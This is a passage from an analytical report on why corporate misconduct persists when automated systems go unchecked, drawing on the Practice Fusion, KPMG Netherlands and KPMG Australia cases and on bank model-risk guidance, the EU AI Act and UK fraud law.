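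The admissions are in the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020). The two companies first discussed software that would screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but never pursued it. Practice Fusion knew the drug maker was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses. By April 2015, a sales director had calculated that an alert about pain would bring the drug maker 2,777 extra patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue.

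Practice Fusion also knew that it was unlawful to sell alerts on the basis of such returns on investment (ROI). The sales director told colleagues, "Don't include the ROI in the proposal," and explained that they would take the client through it in person. Another employee asked for the pricing model "without saying ROI", then asked for the ROI spreadsheet and added a winking face.

Practice Fusion's clinical staff drafted the alert with the drug maker's director of online marketing. The marketing director and Practice Fusion's sales director then proposed changes that would make extra prescriptions more likely. On 29 January 2016, the marketing director asked for a box that doctors could tick to show they had started a patient on extended-release opioids. These are long-acting and highly addictive, and were the drug maker's main product. Five days later, the sales director sent back a draft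 that listed these opioids as a treatment option.

Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change but had no experience of treating pain or prescribing these drugs. Neither did the sales director, the only employee to earn a commission on the deal. So the reviewer had a suitable title and the power to refuse, but not the knowledge to judge what the drug maker wanted.

In March 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published guidelines advising doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and, when prescribing opioids, to start with short-acting ones. People at both companies, including the chief medical officer, read the guidelines while designing the alert but did not follow them. The finished menu presented opioids, including extended-release ones, as equal alternatives to physical therapy and ordinary painkillers.

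Practice Fusion also had to justify the alert, at least formally. It understood that alerts had to follow medical guidelines, and the contract stated that this one would follow national guidelines and would not encourage doctors to prescribe the drug maker's products. Both companies knew that the alert was meant to sell more extended-release opioids. Like the manager's letter from the plumbers, the contract's promise was specific enough to check. A pain specialist could have compared the menu with the guidelines in an afternoon.

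At least two people had doubts. An employee who had warned a colleague about the legal risks in 2014 saw the sales presentation in September 2015 and emailed someone else that "marketing folks were in the room". The email also mentioned several errors and ended, "Please do not share. Just be aware". In December 2016, a lawyer at the drug maker pointed out that the company had not given the alert a proper legal review and considered pausing it, but it stayed on. When the drug maker's lawyers did review the alert, the sales director gathered the documents for them, and none of the documents explained the commercial aim.

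The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. That comparison alone can't prove that the alert was the cause, since doctors who see more patients in pain would also see more alerts. Under the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), Practice Fusion would have to admit that the alerts caused tens of thousands of extra prescriptions only if it broke the agreement.

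Federal investigators uncovered the scheme without much help from Practice Fusion, which told them more than once that it had found nothing troubling and tried to limit the documents it handed over. Prosecutors then conducted part of the investigation covertly. Practice Fusion's parent company reported a grand jury subpoena in March 2019, according to Bricker Graydon's *EHR vendor Practice Fusion agrees to $145 million settlement*. Practice Fusion began to cooperate that spring, once prosecutors said they were ready to bring charges.

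Practice Fusion's software suggested a treatment plan if a patient twice reported pain of four or more out of ten within about four months. This alert was not AI as people now use the term, although Bloomberg Law presented the case as an example of AI in healthcare fraud. Anyone at the company could have understood the rule and the menu attached to it, so none of the delay was due to the technology being hard to understand.

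There is little evidence about whether the scheme came to seem normal. The winking face suggests that some sales staff joked together about the rule they were breaking, and such jokes help people excuse themselves. But after July 2016 the software repeated the suggestion without anyone having to be persuaded again.

### Test answers at KPMG Netherlands

At the Dutch branch of KPMG, another Big Four firm, the system was an online training platform. Staff took courses on subjects such as auditing standards, independence and professional ethics, and the platform recorded who passed the final test. The firm relied on those passes as evidence that its auditors knew the material.

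The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator of audit firms, found that hundreds of KPMG Netherlands staff shared test questions and answers, mostly by email, or took tests together between October 2017 and December 2022 (*Order Instituting Disciplinary Proceedings, Making Findings, and Imposing Sanctions*, 2024). KPMG later confirmed that at least 500 people had cheated, according to Dutch News (*KPMG Nederland fined $25m for cheating, misleading regulators*, 2024).

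The firm's management board formally had ultimate responsibility for quality control and reviewed it every year. But the firm monitored only whether people had completed their courses, and nobody checked that the passes were valid. A record that someone had passed could be accurate even if a colleague had supplied every answer.

In June 2019 the firm learned that KPMG's American branch had settled a case about the same kind of cheating. A year later it learned that hundreds of people had shared answers at a KPMG centre in India that supported its audits. It still took almost no steps to investigate its own staff until a whistleblower came forward in July 2022. Most of the people involved cheated at least once after the American case became public.

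Some of the people responsible for quality control were cheating too. Marc Hogeboom, who became head of the audit practice and joined the management board in January 2020, got several subordinates to sit with him that year while he took online tests. The chairman of the supervisory board, whose job included holding the management board to account, had a staff member sit with him for two tests in 2021. He left for a meeting before finishing one of them, and the staff member completed it for him.

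The firm did not require anyone to explain how they had passed. In early 2021 it began to tell staff explicitly not to share answers, and in late 2021 it added the subject to the yearly form on which they confirmed that they had followed the code of conduct. The cheating continued into 2022. Staff who had already cheated could easily sign the form too, and nobody checked the signed forms against the emails.

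Even when someone did give an explanation, nobody checked it. In December 2022 Hogeboom told the chief executive that a subordinate had sent him test answers. He said this happened between 2015 and 2017 and that he had reported it to the partner who then headed compliance. In fact it happened in 2019, when that partner no longer held the post and was working under Hogeboom on an audit. The chief executive did not try to confirm the story, though a single call to that partner might have exposed it. The truth came out six months later, after a second whistleblower described other cheating by Hogeboom.

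There is good evidence that cheating became routine in this case. It lasted five years, reached the top of the firm and continued after a public scandal in another branch. But people still knew it was against the rules. Hogeboom told the subordinate in 2019 that sending the answers was wrong, then did much the same himself in 2020. That is closer to excusing a known offence than to the honest drift that Vaughan found at NASA.

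The firm paid a $25 million penalty, the largest the PCAOB had ever imposed, according to PCAOB (2024). Hogeboom paid $150,000, and the PCAOB permanently barred him from working for the audit firms it oversees. Both accepted the orders without admitting or denying the findings.

### AI in the exam at KPMG Australia

KPMG's Australian branch had a similar history. The PCAOB fined it $450,000 in September 2021 for cheating on internal tests (Ho, 2021, *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors*). The firm then tightened its rules and policing, and in 2024 it began monitoring tests for AI use. Andrew Yates, the chief executive at the time, said the firm found cases as soon as monitoring began (Australian Financial Review, 2026, *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat*).

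Between July 2025 and February 2026 the firm caught 28 people. One was a partner and registered company auditor taking a course about AI. Staff could download the course manual and consult it during the test, but in July the partner uploaded it to an AI tool to answer a question, which the rules forbade. The firm's software detected this in August. The firm fined the partner more than A$10,000 and ordered a retake, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026).

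KPMG Australia monitors more than 20,000 tests a year, so 28 cases in about seven months is roughly one for every 400 tests. The true rate must be at least that high and could be much higher, because someone who photographs the screen with a private phone may leave no trace on the firm's network. It is also unclear from this figure whether AI made cheating more common or only replaced an older method, as with the fake receipts.

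The Dutch branch monitored only completion, and the same kind of misconduct ran there for five years. The Australian firm looked for it and caught a partner within about a month. The cases also differed in other ways. The Australian firm had already paid a fine for cheating, and an upload to an AI tool may be easier to detect than a whispered answer.

The firm's monitoring also doesn't cover everything. In March 2026, a senator told parliament of a whistleblower's allegations, unrelated to AI or tests, that KPMG partners had used clients' confidential information to win audit contracts. Xinhua's *KPMG Australia to cut hundreds of jobs amid audit leaks scandal* (2026) reports that the firm admitted in May that it had known of the allegations since 2024 and had not investigated them rigorously enough. The affair shows that an organisation can be quick to detect one kind of misconduct and slow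 to deal with another, particularly if the second brings in business.

### Whether cheating on a test is fraud

None of the regulators treated the shared answers as fraud. The PCAOB found that KPMG Netherlands had broken quality control standards and that Hogeboom had knowingly and recklessly contributed to this. In Australia, the 28 people broke their employer's rules, and the partner reported the matter to a professional body, which opened an investigation.

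A lawyer could argue that some of the conduct still fits the definition of fraud. An auditor who passes a test with someone else's answers deceives the firm, and perhaps also the body that counts the course towards a professional licence. In return, the auditor keeps the licence and saves an evening of study. But many people would hesitate to call that a gain in the legal sense, and it would be difficult to prove that a client lost anything. Clients paid for audits, and in its order on Hogeboom the PCAOB identifies no audit that went wrong because of the cheating.

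The Dutch firm's statements to the regulator are closer to fraud. In March 2022 it wrote that there were "no indications of improper answer sharing", and both boards received the letter for approval before it was sent. Unlike the SAIC case, this one does not depend on combining what different employees knew, because Hogeboom knew about his own cheating and sat on the board that approved the letter. The PCAOB called the statements misrepresentations and dealt with them under its disciplinary rules.

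Practice Fusion faced criminal charges for taking kickbacks and conspiring to do so, which didn't require prosecutors to show that anyone had lied to the doctors. Fraud was at issue in the civil settlement, part of which concerned how the software had obtained its official certification. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the government concluded that Practice Fusion had caused doctors to submit false claims when they claimed public subsidies for using certified software. Those doctors may have believed their claims were true, which shows how a company can cause false claims through people acting honestly.

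The three cases contain an alleged fraud that no court has tried, an admitted kickback scheme, and a great deal of cheating that regulators punished, but not as fraud. They are therefore evidence about how misconduct survives in organisations, and only partly about fraud.

### How the four steps fare

Kaiser does not fit well with step 1, that nobody has to check or justify the outputs. If the government's account is right, Kaiser's compliance office did its job and a rule required support for each diagnosis. Practice Fusion and KPMG Netherlands also had somebody in charge, but Practice Fusion's reviewer lacked the ability to judge the alert, and KPMG's management board did not have anyone check the passes. These two cases support step 1 only if it means that nobody with the duty, ability and authority to check the outputs did so, not that nobody was in charge.

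The KPMG case provides the strongest evidence for step 2, that misconduct then continues unchecked. In the Netherlands, cheating went on for years without monitoring, and the Australian branch found cases as soon as it began monitoring for AI use. But Kaiser's case suggests that an organisation can introduce the missing oversight and still continue the misconduct if the people who receive the auditor's report have a target to meet.

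All three cases support step 3, which places the opportunity in the organisation. Nobody needed to see inside a complicated model to find the late addenda, the opioid menu or the shared answers. Technology mattered because it increased the scale. Kaiser could hardly have searched so many histories without computers, and no sales team could have made Practice Fusion's suggestion seven million times a month. None of the systems was opaque, so the cases are no test of the rival view that opacity creates opportunities of its own.

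KPMG Netherlands is the clearest example of step 4, in which misuse becomes normal, and people there had to repeat the misconduct themselves. At Practice Fusion, software repeated it, and there is almost no sign that attitudes changed. This fits the suggestion that an automated practice can continue without people getting used to it, though two cases are far too few to establish a pattern. Kaiser falls between the two, since its programme depended on thousands of separate decisions by doctors, some of whom protested.

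### The problem with exposed cases

We know about each of these cases because somebody exposed it. They can show how a gap in checking might let misconduct continue, but not how often such gaps lead to fraud. To measure how often, we would also need to count the organisations that have the same gap and no fraud, and those where a fraud continues undetected.

The distortion can be large. Suppose 100 companies have a validator and 100 do not. Five of the companies with a validator commit fraud, and the validators expose four of them. Twenty of the companies without one commit fraud, but outsiders expose only three. A researcher who collects only exposed cases will find four frauds at companies with validators and three at companies without, and will miss the 80 companies that had no validator and committed no fraud. Validators will seem to make no difference, even though fraud is four times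 as common without them.

Hindsight can make a missing control seem more important than it was. After a scandal, investigators look for a missing control, and in any large organisation they will probably find one. According to its agreement with prosecutors, Practice Fusion had "deficiencies in its compliance controls", but many software companies that never took a kickback may have similar deficiencies.

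The most thoroughly normalised frauds are the least likely to be in this sample, because insiders are less likely to report them. Whistleblowers exposed the practices at Kaiser and KPMG Netherlands, but if everyone at another insurer had accepted the late diagnoses, there would be no lawsuit to read. The sample therefore can't show how often insiders speak up, and the five years at KPMG Netherlands may be short compared with schemes that nobody has reported.

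In August 2026 The Villages Health, a Florida provider owned by the insurer Humana, agreed to pay $542 million over allegations that it had invented diagnosis codes between 2020 and 2024, before Humana bought it, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*. The case makes it more believable that the payment rules tempt providers to exaggerate, but adding more scandals doesn't show how many providers are honest.

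Organisations that nobody has accused are more informative to examine. After the KPMG scandal, the Dutch regulator ordered all the big accountancy firms to investigate themselves, according to Dutch News. In June 2025 the PCAOB fined the Dutch branches of Deloitte, PwC and EY a total of $8.5 million after finding that hundreds of people at each firm had shared answers between 2018 and 2022 (PCAOB, 2025). Cheating had therefore occurred at all of the Big Four in the Netherlands, and anyone who knew only about the whistleblower's report would have badly underestimated it. But all four firms had weak monitoring, so comparing them can't show how much cheating better checks would have prevented.

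Statistics on whole populations can also help, and they don't depend on a whistleblower. Medicare stopped paying extra for dementia diagnoses in 2014, partly because it feared exaggeration, and started again in 2020. New dementia diagnoses in Medicare Advantage then rose by 11.5% relative to traditional Medicare, according to research cited in a Senate report that KFF Health News describes. The increase could include both false diagnoses and real dementia that doctors previously had less reason to record, so someone would still have to read the patients' files to tell them apart.

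### The cases side by side

KPMG's two branches have separate columns because only the Australian one was looking for the misconduct. The Kaiser column gives the government's allegations.

| | Kaiser Permanente | Practice Fusion | KPMG Netherlands | KPMG Australia (AI cheating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Searched patient histories for diagnoses to add | Showed doctors an alert that listed opioids as an option | Recorded who had passed training tests | Recorded who had passed training tests |
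| Who had to check | Doctors and the compliance office | A chief medical officer with no experience of treating pain | The management board, but monitoring covered only completion | The firm, which has monitored for AI since 2024 |
| Were reasons required? | Yes, but doctors added them after the visit | On paper, as a promise to follow guidelines | No, only a yearly confirmation from late 2021 | Not for a pass |
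| How long it lasted | 2009 to 2018 | July 2016 to spring 2019 | October 2017 to December 2022 | The partner's case took about a month to detect |
| Did it become routine? | As a procedure, though some doctors objected | The software repeated it; little evidence about attitudes | Yes, including among senior leaders | Unclear |
| Who exposed it | Employees who sued | Federal investigators | Whistleblowers | The firm's own monitoring |
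| Result in law | Settlement with no finding of liability | Admitted kickbacks; deferred prosecution | Breaches of quality control rules, neither admitted nor denied | A fine by the employer; a professional body is investigating |
| Steps it supports | 3, and 4 in part | 1 in part, 2 and 3 | 1 in part, 2, 3 and 4 | 2, by contrast with the Netherlands |
| Steps it weakens | 1, because checkers existed | 4, slightly | 1, if it means that nobody was in charge | None clearly |

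## What happens when someone is made responsible

If a fraud lasts because nobody has to check a system, making someone responsible for checking it should end the fraud sooner. Lawmakers and regulators have tried this in several forms. Banks have the longest experience, because US regulators told them how to check their models well before most companies had any AI.

### Effective challenge in banks

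In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It covered models, meaning quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which meant that objective, informed people should examine each model critically and be able to get it changed.

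The regulators wrote that effective challenge takes incentives, competence and influence. Competence and influence correspond to the ability and authority that the person responsible for validation needs. Incentives matter as well as duty, because a company can tell an employee to look for errors but pay a bonus that shrinks with each one found. SR 11-7 therefore called for validators who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. It also called for every model to be reviewed at least once a year.

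The Federal Reserve and OCC had a good reason not to leave checking a model to its users. Users are "less likely to challenge an outcome that results in an advantage for ...", and may even take favourable results as a sign that the model is sound. A finance director who sees repair costs fall after a change to the invoice software is in the same position.

Independent review failed at JPMorgan Chase in January 2012, when reviewers approved a new model for estimating how much one of the bank's trading portfolios could lose on a bad day. The model roughly halved the estimate. According to the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), the reviewers knew that staff ran the calculation by hand in spreadsheets, and they may have overlooked such flaws because the trading unit was pressing for approval. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average,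 which made the portfolio look safer than it was. The portfolio later lost more than $6 billion, though the model was only partly to blame. The formula was a mistake, not a fraud, but the reviewers had a duty to check it and the formal power to refuse it, and they still let through an error that suited the people who wanted the model.

### What the 2026 guidance leaves out

In April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, enough independence and the standing to bring about changes. Under the guidance, sound practice includes naming the people responsible for each stage of a model's life, usually validating a model before its first use, and validating vendors' products too. A bank that customises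 a vendor's model should document and justify the adjustments. This comes close to a justification requirement, since a changed setting like the one in the invoice example would need a reason.

A footnote excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The regulators call both "novel and rapidly evolving". They also exclude software that follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind it. Suppose a large bank uses the invoice software. The guidance applies if an older statistical program scores each repair, but not if a language model reads the invoice or a fixed rule assigns the category. The bank could therefore take the same decision out of scope by replacing the statistical program with a language model.

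SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and even for them, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

Banks still have some general duties. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect a bank to use its own risk management and governance practices to decide the controls on any tool that the guidance doesn't cover. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". A bank therefore can't ignore what its chatbot does, but SR 26-2 doesn't call for independent validation of the chatbot's outputs.

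In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has separately called for a review of whether the existing guidance is "fit for the future" (Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026)). The request had not appeared by mid-June, according to the security company DefenseStorm (2026), and does not seem to have appeared by early December. In September, regulators asked for comments on a related subject, the risks of relying on outside vendors (Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026)), and in November they extended the deadline (Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*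 (2026)).

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, gives its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use "super intelligence", the OCC's new term for AI. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls should depend on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), boards may name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. People who monitor a system without approving each action should have the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The advice is sensible and covers much of what SR 26-2 leaves out, but it creates no enforceable standard.

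Other officials want more than advice. State attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions and risk tiers for examiners (*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape, 2026). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap policies that make it harder to criticise banks (*Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, Law360). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three top US regulators have also been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

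### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, assigns responsibility more directly. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system in their work, to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Few laws come as close to requiring that one person have the duty, ability and authority to check a system.

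Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 86 also requires deployers to explain certain decisions when people who are seriously affected by them ask.

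The duties in Article 26 were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring of individuals, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. There is therefore no record yet of how well they work.

The requirement to appoint a competent overseer would not help the plumbers in the invoice example in any case, because sorting invoices is not on the EU's list. It would apply to a lender whose software scores individual borrowers, but not to a company whose software determines what thousands of small suppliers earn. The EU drew up the list mainly to protect health, safety and fundamental rights rather than to prevent fraud.

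### The UK offence of failure to prevent fraud

British law lets companies decide who checks what, but punishes a company if a fraud occurs and its procedures were inadequate. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created the offence of failure to prevent fraud, which came into force on 1 September 2025. An organisation is liable if an employee, agent or other associated person commits one of the listed frauds intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. Prosecutors don't have to show that any director knew.

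The law applies to large organisations, meaning those that meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The penalty is an unlimited fine. An organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable in the circumstances to have none.

The Home Office's *Guidance to organisations on the offence of failure to prevent fraud* (2024) sets out six principles for fraud prevention procedures: commitment from the top, risk assessment, proportionate controls, due diligence, communication and regular review. It suggests using the fraud triangle to work out where the risks are, and warns that a court will rarely consider it reasonable for a company not to have assessed its risks at all.

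The invoice scheme fits this offence well because the manager works for the company and cheats suppliers for its benefit. If a British court found that the manager had committed fraud, the company would have to explain why nobody compared the categories with the contracts. Saying that each department thought another was doing it would be a poor answer. A company that kept a list of its AI systems, tested a sample of outputs and looked into complaints would have a much better one, even if the manager had evaded these measures.

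The word "reasonable" lets the law cover technology that nobody foresaw in 2023, but it leaves companies unsure what they have to do. A cautious legal department may produce training slides and signed policies, which are easy to show a court, before it pays anyone to read invoices.

### Three lines

Many large organisations divide the work of control according to the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The first line is the managers who do the work and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists in areas such as risk and compliance, who advise and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board on whether the first two lines are working.

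At the invoice company, accounts payable would be the first line, responsible for the categories. A compliance officer who knows the contracts would test the categories, and internal audit would assess whether those tests could detect a false one. SR 26-2 gives internal audit a similar role of evaluating the checks without repeating them.

The model helps a company see which job is unfilled. It doesn't require anyone to read a contract, though, and three lines are no better than one if all of them rely on the software's own record. The second line also needs management's backing. According to the allegations against Kaiser, its compliance office found the inappropriate diagnoses and managers ignored it.

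### Whether controls reduce fraud

Companies most often quote figures from the ACFE's 2026 Report to the Nations, such as the 55% lower median loss at organisations with management review. This difference does not show that introducing such a review would halve a company's losses.

The comparison can't show that. Careful companies may also pay better or hire better managers. Some companies tighten their controls after a fraud, or buy more because they expect trouble.

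Another problem is that the ACFE's data can include only frauds that somebody found. Suppose two companies each suffer the same five frauds, of $10,000, $20,000, $50,000, $200,000 and $500,000. The first has no management review and discovers only the three largest, so its median loss is $200,000. The second has a review that discovers all five, so its median loss is $50,000. The review appears to cut the typical loss by 75%, but both companies lost $780,000. It was useful for finding the two smallest frauds, but it didn't prevent the larger ones.

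Field experiments avoid these problems by choosing at random who is subject to oversight. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Benjamin Olken (2007) studied about 600 Indonesian villages preparing to build roads with public money. Officials in some villages were told in advance that government auditors would certainly examine their project, whereas the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers working for Olken then dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. Guaranteeing an audit reduced the share of spending that went missing from about 28% to about 19%.

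This is good evidence that checks can deter theft and that they have limits, because most of the losses still occurred. Olken also found that village officials' relatives were more likely to get jobs on the audited projects, so some of the corruption may have shifted to forms that auditors were less likely to object to.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is closer to the invoice example, because the organisations under inspection gained from false results and outsiders suffered. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed this for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These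 auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

Both groups of factories already had a named auditor with the skill to take the measurements. The experiment changed whom the auditor had to please and whether anyone would check the auditor. Because it changed several things at once, it can't show which mattered most, but it strongly supports SR 11-7's inclusion of incentives. For the invoice company, it suggests that the validator shouldn't report to the manager with the cost target.

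Neither experiment involved AI. The threat of an audit might be less effective against an automated fraud, since the person who set it up may have left, but auditors should find it more easily because it repeats.

### Audits that check the paperwork

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, gave the best-known reason to doubt that more checking means more control. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), he described how auditing grew rapidly in Britain, spreading from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors can't examine everything these organisations do, so they increasingly examine the organisations' own control systems instead. The organisations respond by producing whatever records an auditor can check. This gives everyone some reassurance, but the reassurance may have little to do with the quality of the work.

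KPMG Netherlands, an audit firm, fits this description. It kept excellent records of who had completed its ethics training while people at the firm shared the answers. A company could treat AI the same way, recording that every system has an owner and that every owner has signed a form, 98% of them on time, without ever comparing an invoice with a contract.

Power identified a real tendency, but it isn't inevitable. If auditors choose 40 invoices at random and read the contracts, better paperwork won't help the company pass. The Gujarat experiment shows the same thing, because the repeat measurements were of the factories' smoke, not their files. Power's argument is therefore most useful as a reason to ask what evidence a checker looks at.

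### Overseers who can't do what the policy asks

Even an overseer who looks at the right evidence may not be able to use it well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and finds that they rely on abilities people mostly lack. In experiments and in practice, people often follow bad algorithmic advice and override good advice, and telling them to use their judgement doesn't reliably help. The policies can then do harm, because a human overseer makes a faulty system seem acceptable and gives its makers someone else to blame.

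Article 26 is open to this objection because a deployer could appoint a trained overseer with full authority who still can't tell which of 500 job applicants the software has misjudged.

The objection is weaker for invoices, where the reviewer can look up the right answer. Much of the evidence behind it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. But Green is probably right that one careful reviewer isn't much protection for the lender whose software rates risky borrowers as safe.

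Green still sees a role for oversight. Before a government agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review both. A company could run a cheap test of its own oversight. It could put false categories on 50 invoices, hold back the payments, and count how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds only ten, naming a reviewer has not solved the company's problem.

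### When more governance means less control

Power and Green argue that oversight can achieve less than promised, and Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that it can make things worse. Frimpong distinguishes governance formalisation, meaning visible structures such as committees and policies, from governance control, meaning the ability to change what an AI system does. Under heavy regulation, formalisation may grow while control shrinks.

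Frimpong gives the example of a bank's lending software. The technology team runs it, compliance interprets the rules, lawyers handle the liability, a data team manages the data and operational managers act on the results. Each new regulation tends to add another group, so the power to decide is split more widely. Some of the new groups can advise but not veto. The bank may also buy more of its models and compliance tools from vendors, which moves control outside the bank even though the bank stays accountable. When something goes wrong, nobody is sure who can act.

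Suppose the reviewer at the invoice company discovers the false categories, but changing the setting requires approval from IT, legal, compliance, purchasing and finance in turn. If each approval takes four working days, the software runs for another 20 working days after the problem is found. At five fraudulent invoices a day, the company underpays 100 more suppliers in that time.

Frimpong offers a theory without data and calls its propositions exploratory. Several could be tested, because Frimpong lists signs to look for, such as overlapping committees, unclear veto rights and slow responses to incidents. Comparing large banks with small ones could mislead, because large banks have more regulation, more committees and more complicated AI, and any of these could slow them down. A better test would follow similar banks before and after a new rule that applied to only some of them.

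The hypothesis also leaves more room for assigning responsibility than its name suggests. Frimpong wants companies to define clearly who owns each system, concentrate veto power, and make sure somebody can pause a deployment. Frimpong objects to adding another department when the existing ones can't agree.

### When nobody can be held to account

Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI make accountability impossible. They drew on 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with engineers, lawyers and researchers who work on AI to identify 20 conditions that can prevent anyone from being answerable.

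One of these is "nominal responsibility", where a person is formally responsible for a system but has no authority to intervene, as with the executives who can't halt an AI deployment. Another, which came up in the interviews but in none of the papers, is that some of the people building and running AI systems don't know about existing professional standards. This is a serious problem for any rule that assigns duties, because a company where nobody has read a new law won't appoint the validator that law requires.

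Some of these conditions are easier to change than others. A company that has spread responsibility across too many departments can fix that now by allocating it clearly. Other conditions would need new laws or different commercial incentives, which the companies that profit from the present ones will probably resist. Nguyen and colleagues treat holding the AI system itself to account as the hardest case. One interviewee said, "we cannot put an algorithm to jail." No reform can change this, so lawmakers can only make a human answer for the system regardless of fault, or restrict where people may use it.

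The claim that effort can't help is partly true by definition, because it assumes that the arrangement stays as it is. If a company can change who does what, most of the problem becomes practical. The evidence is also limited, because the researchers conducted the interviews for a broader project and so didn't ask about every condition. They warn that the results may not hold in fields with different rules, such as healthcare. Still, the argument is a useful warning against naming an owner just to fill a gap. If a company runs an agent that can rewrite its own instructions and whose actions nobody can trace, making a junior manager responsible for it mostly decides who will take the blame.

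### What each remedy would fix

Companies can make someone responsible in several ways, and these ways solve different problems. The table shows how each would apply to a fraud like the invoice example.

| Remedy | Problem it fixes | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | Nobody has the duty to check | The owner may lack time, knowledge or authority |
| Random sampling | There are too many outputs for anyone to read | Rare frauds, and false outputs that reviewers don't recognise |
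| Ownership of whole batches | Nobody answers for the outputs that no one read | The owner may sign without checking a sample |
| Power to stop the system | The owner finds a fraud but can't end it | Stopping may cost so much that nobody dares |
| Protected reporting | The owner or senior managers ignore the fraud, or commit it | Frauds that nobody notices |

Making a named person responsible is the cheapest remedy and the least effective on its own. It mainly helps where a competent person is already available, such as the head of purchasing in the invoice example, and elsewhere it may only add another signature.

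Sampling gives the owner a check they have time to do, and even 40 random checks a day can expose a scheme that repeats. It also makes ownership of whole batches more than a formality, because the owner can vouch for an error rate even though nobody can honestly vouch for 1,000 invoices one by one. If 800 random checks over a month find no mistakes, and the reviewer would have recognised any mistake, the owner can state with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.4% of the invoices are wrong. An internal auditor could later test that claim and disprove it if it is false.

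Once somebody finds a problem, the owner needs to be able to stop the system, but companies tend to make this power too drastic to use. If the owner switches off the invoice software, 1,000 invoices a day have to be sorted by hand, which takes 25 people if each can sort 40. Few owners would do this on a suspicion. They would be more likely to use a narrower power, such as restoring the previous setting for repairs or holding back only the doubtful categories until someone has read the contracts. The company should decide in advance who can use that power without asking the manager who requested the setting.

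Protected reporting is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on the owner being honest. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where the False Claims Act can reward whistleblowers, and 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so money may not explain the whole gap. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities as a result of speaking up.

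Protecting employees would not be enough at the invoice company, because the software can underpay suppliers without any employee noticing. The plumbers are most likely to notice, but each sees only a small shortfall on a few invoices. They need a way to complain that reaches someone who can read the contract. That person needs to see the complaints together, because a single £40 shortfall looks like a mistake, while the same complaint from 30 plumbers in a month would be hard to explain that way.
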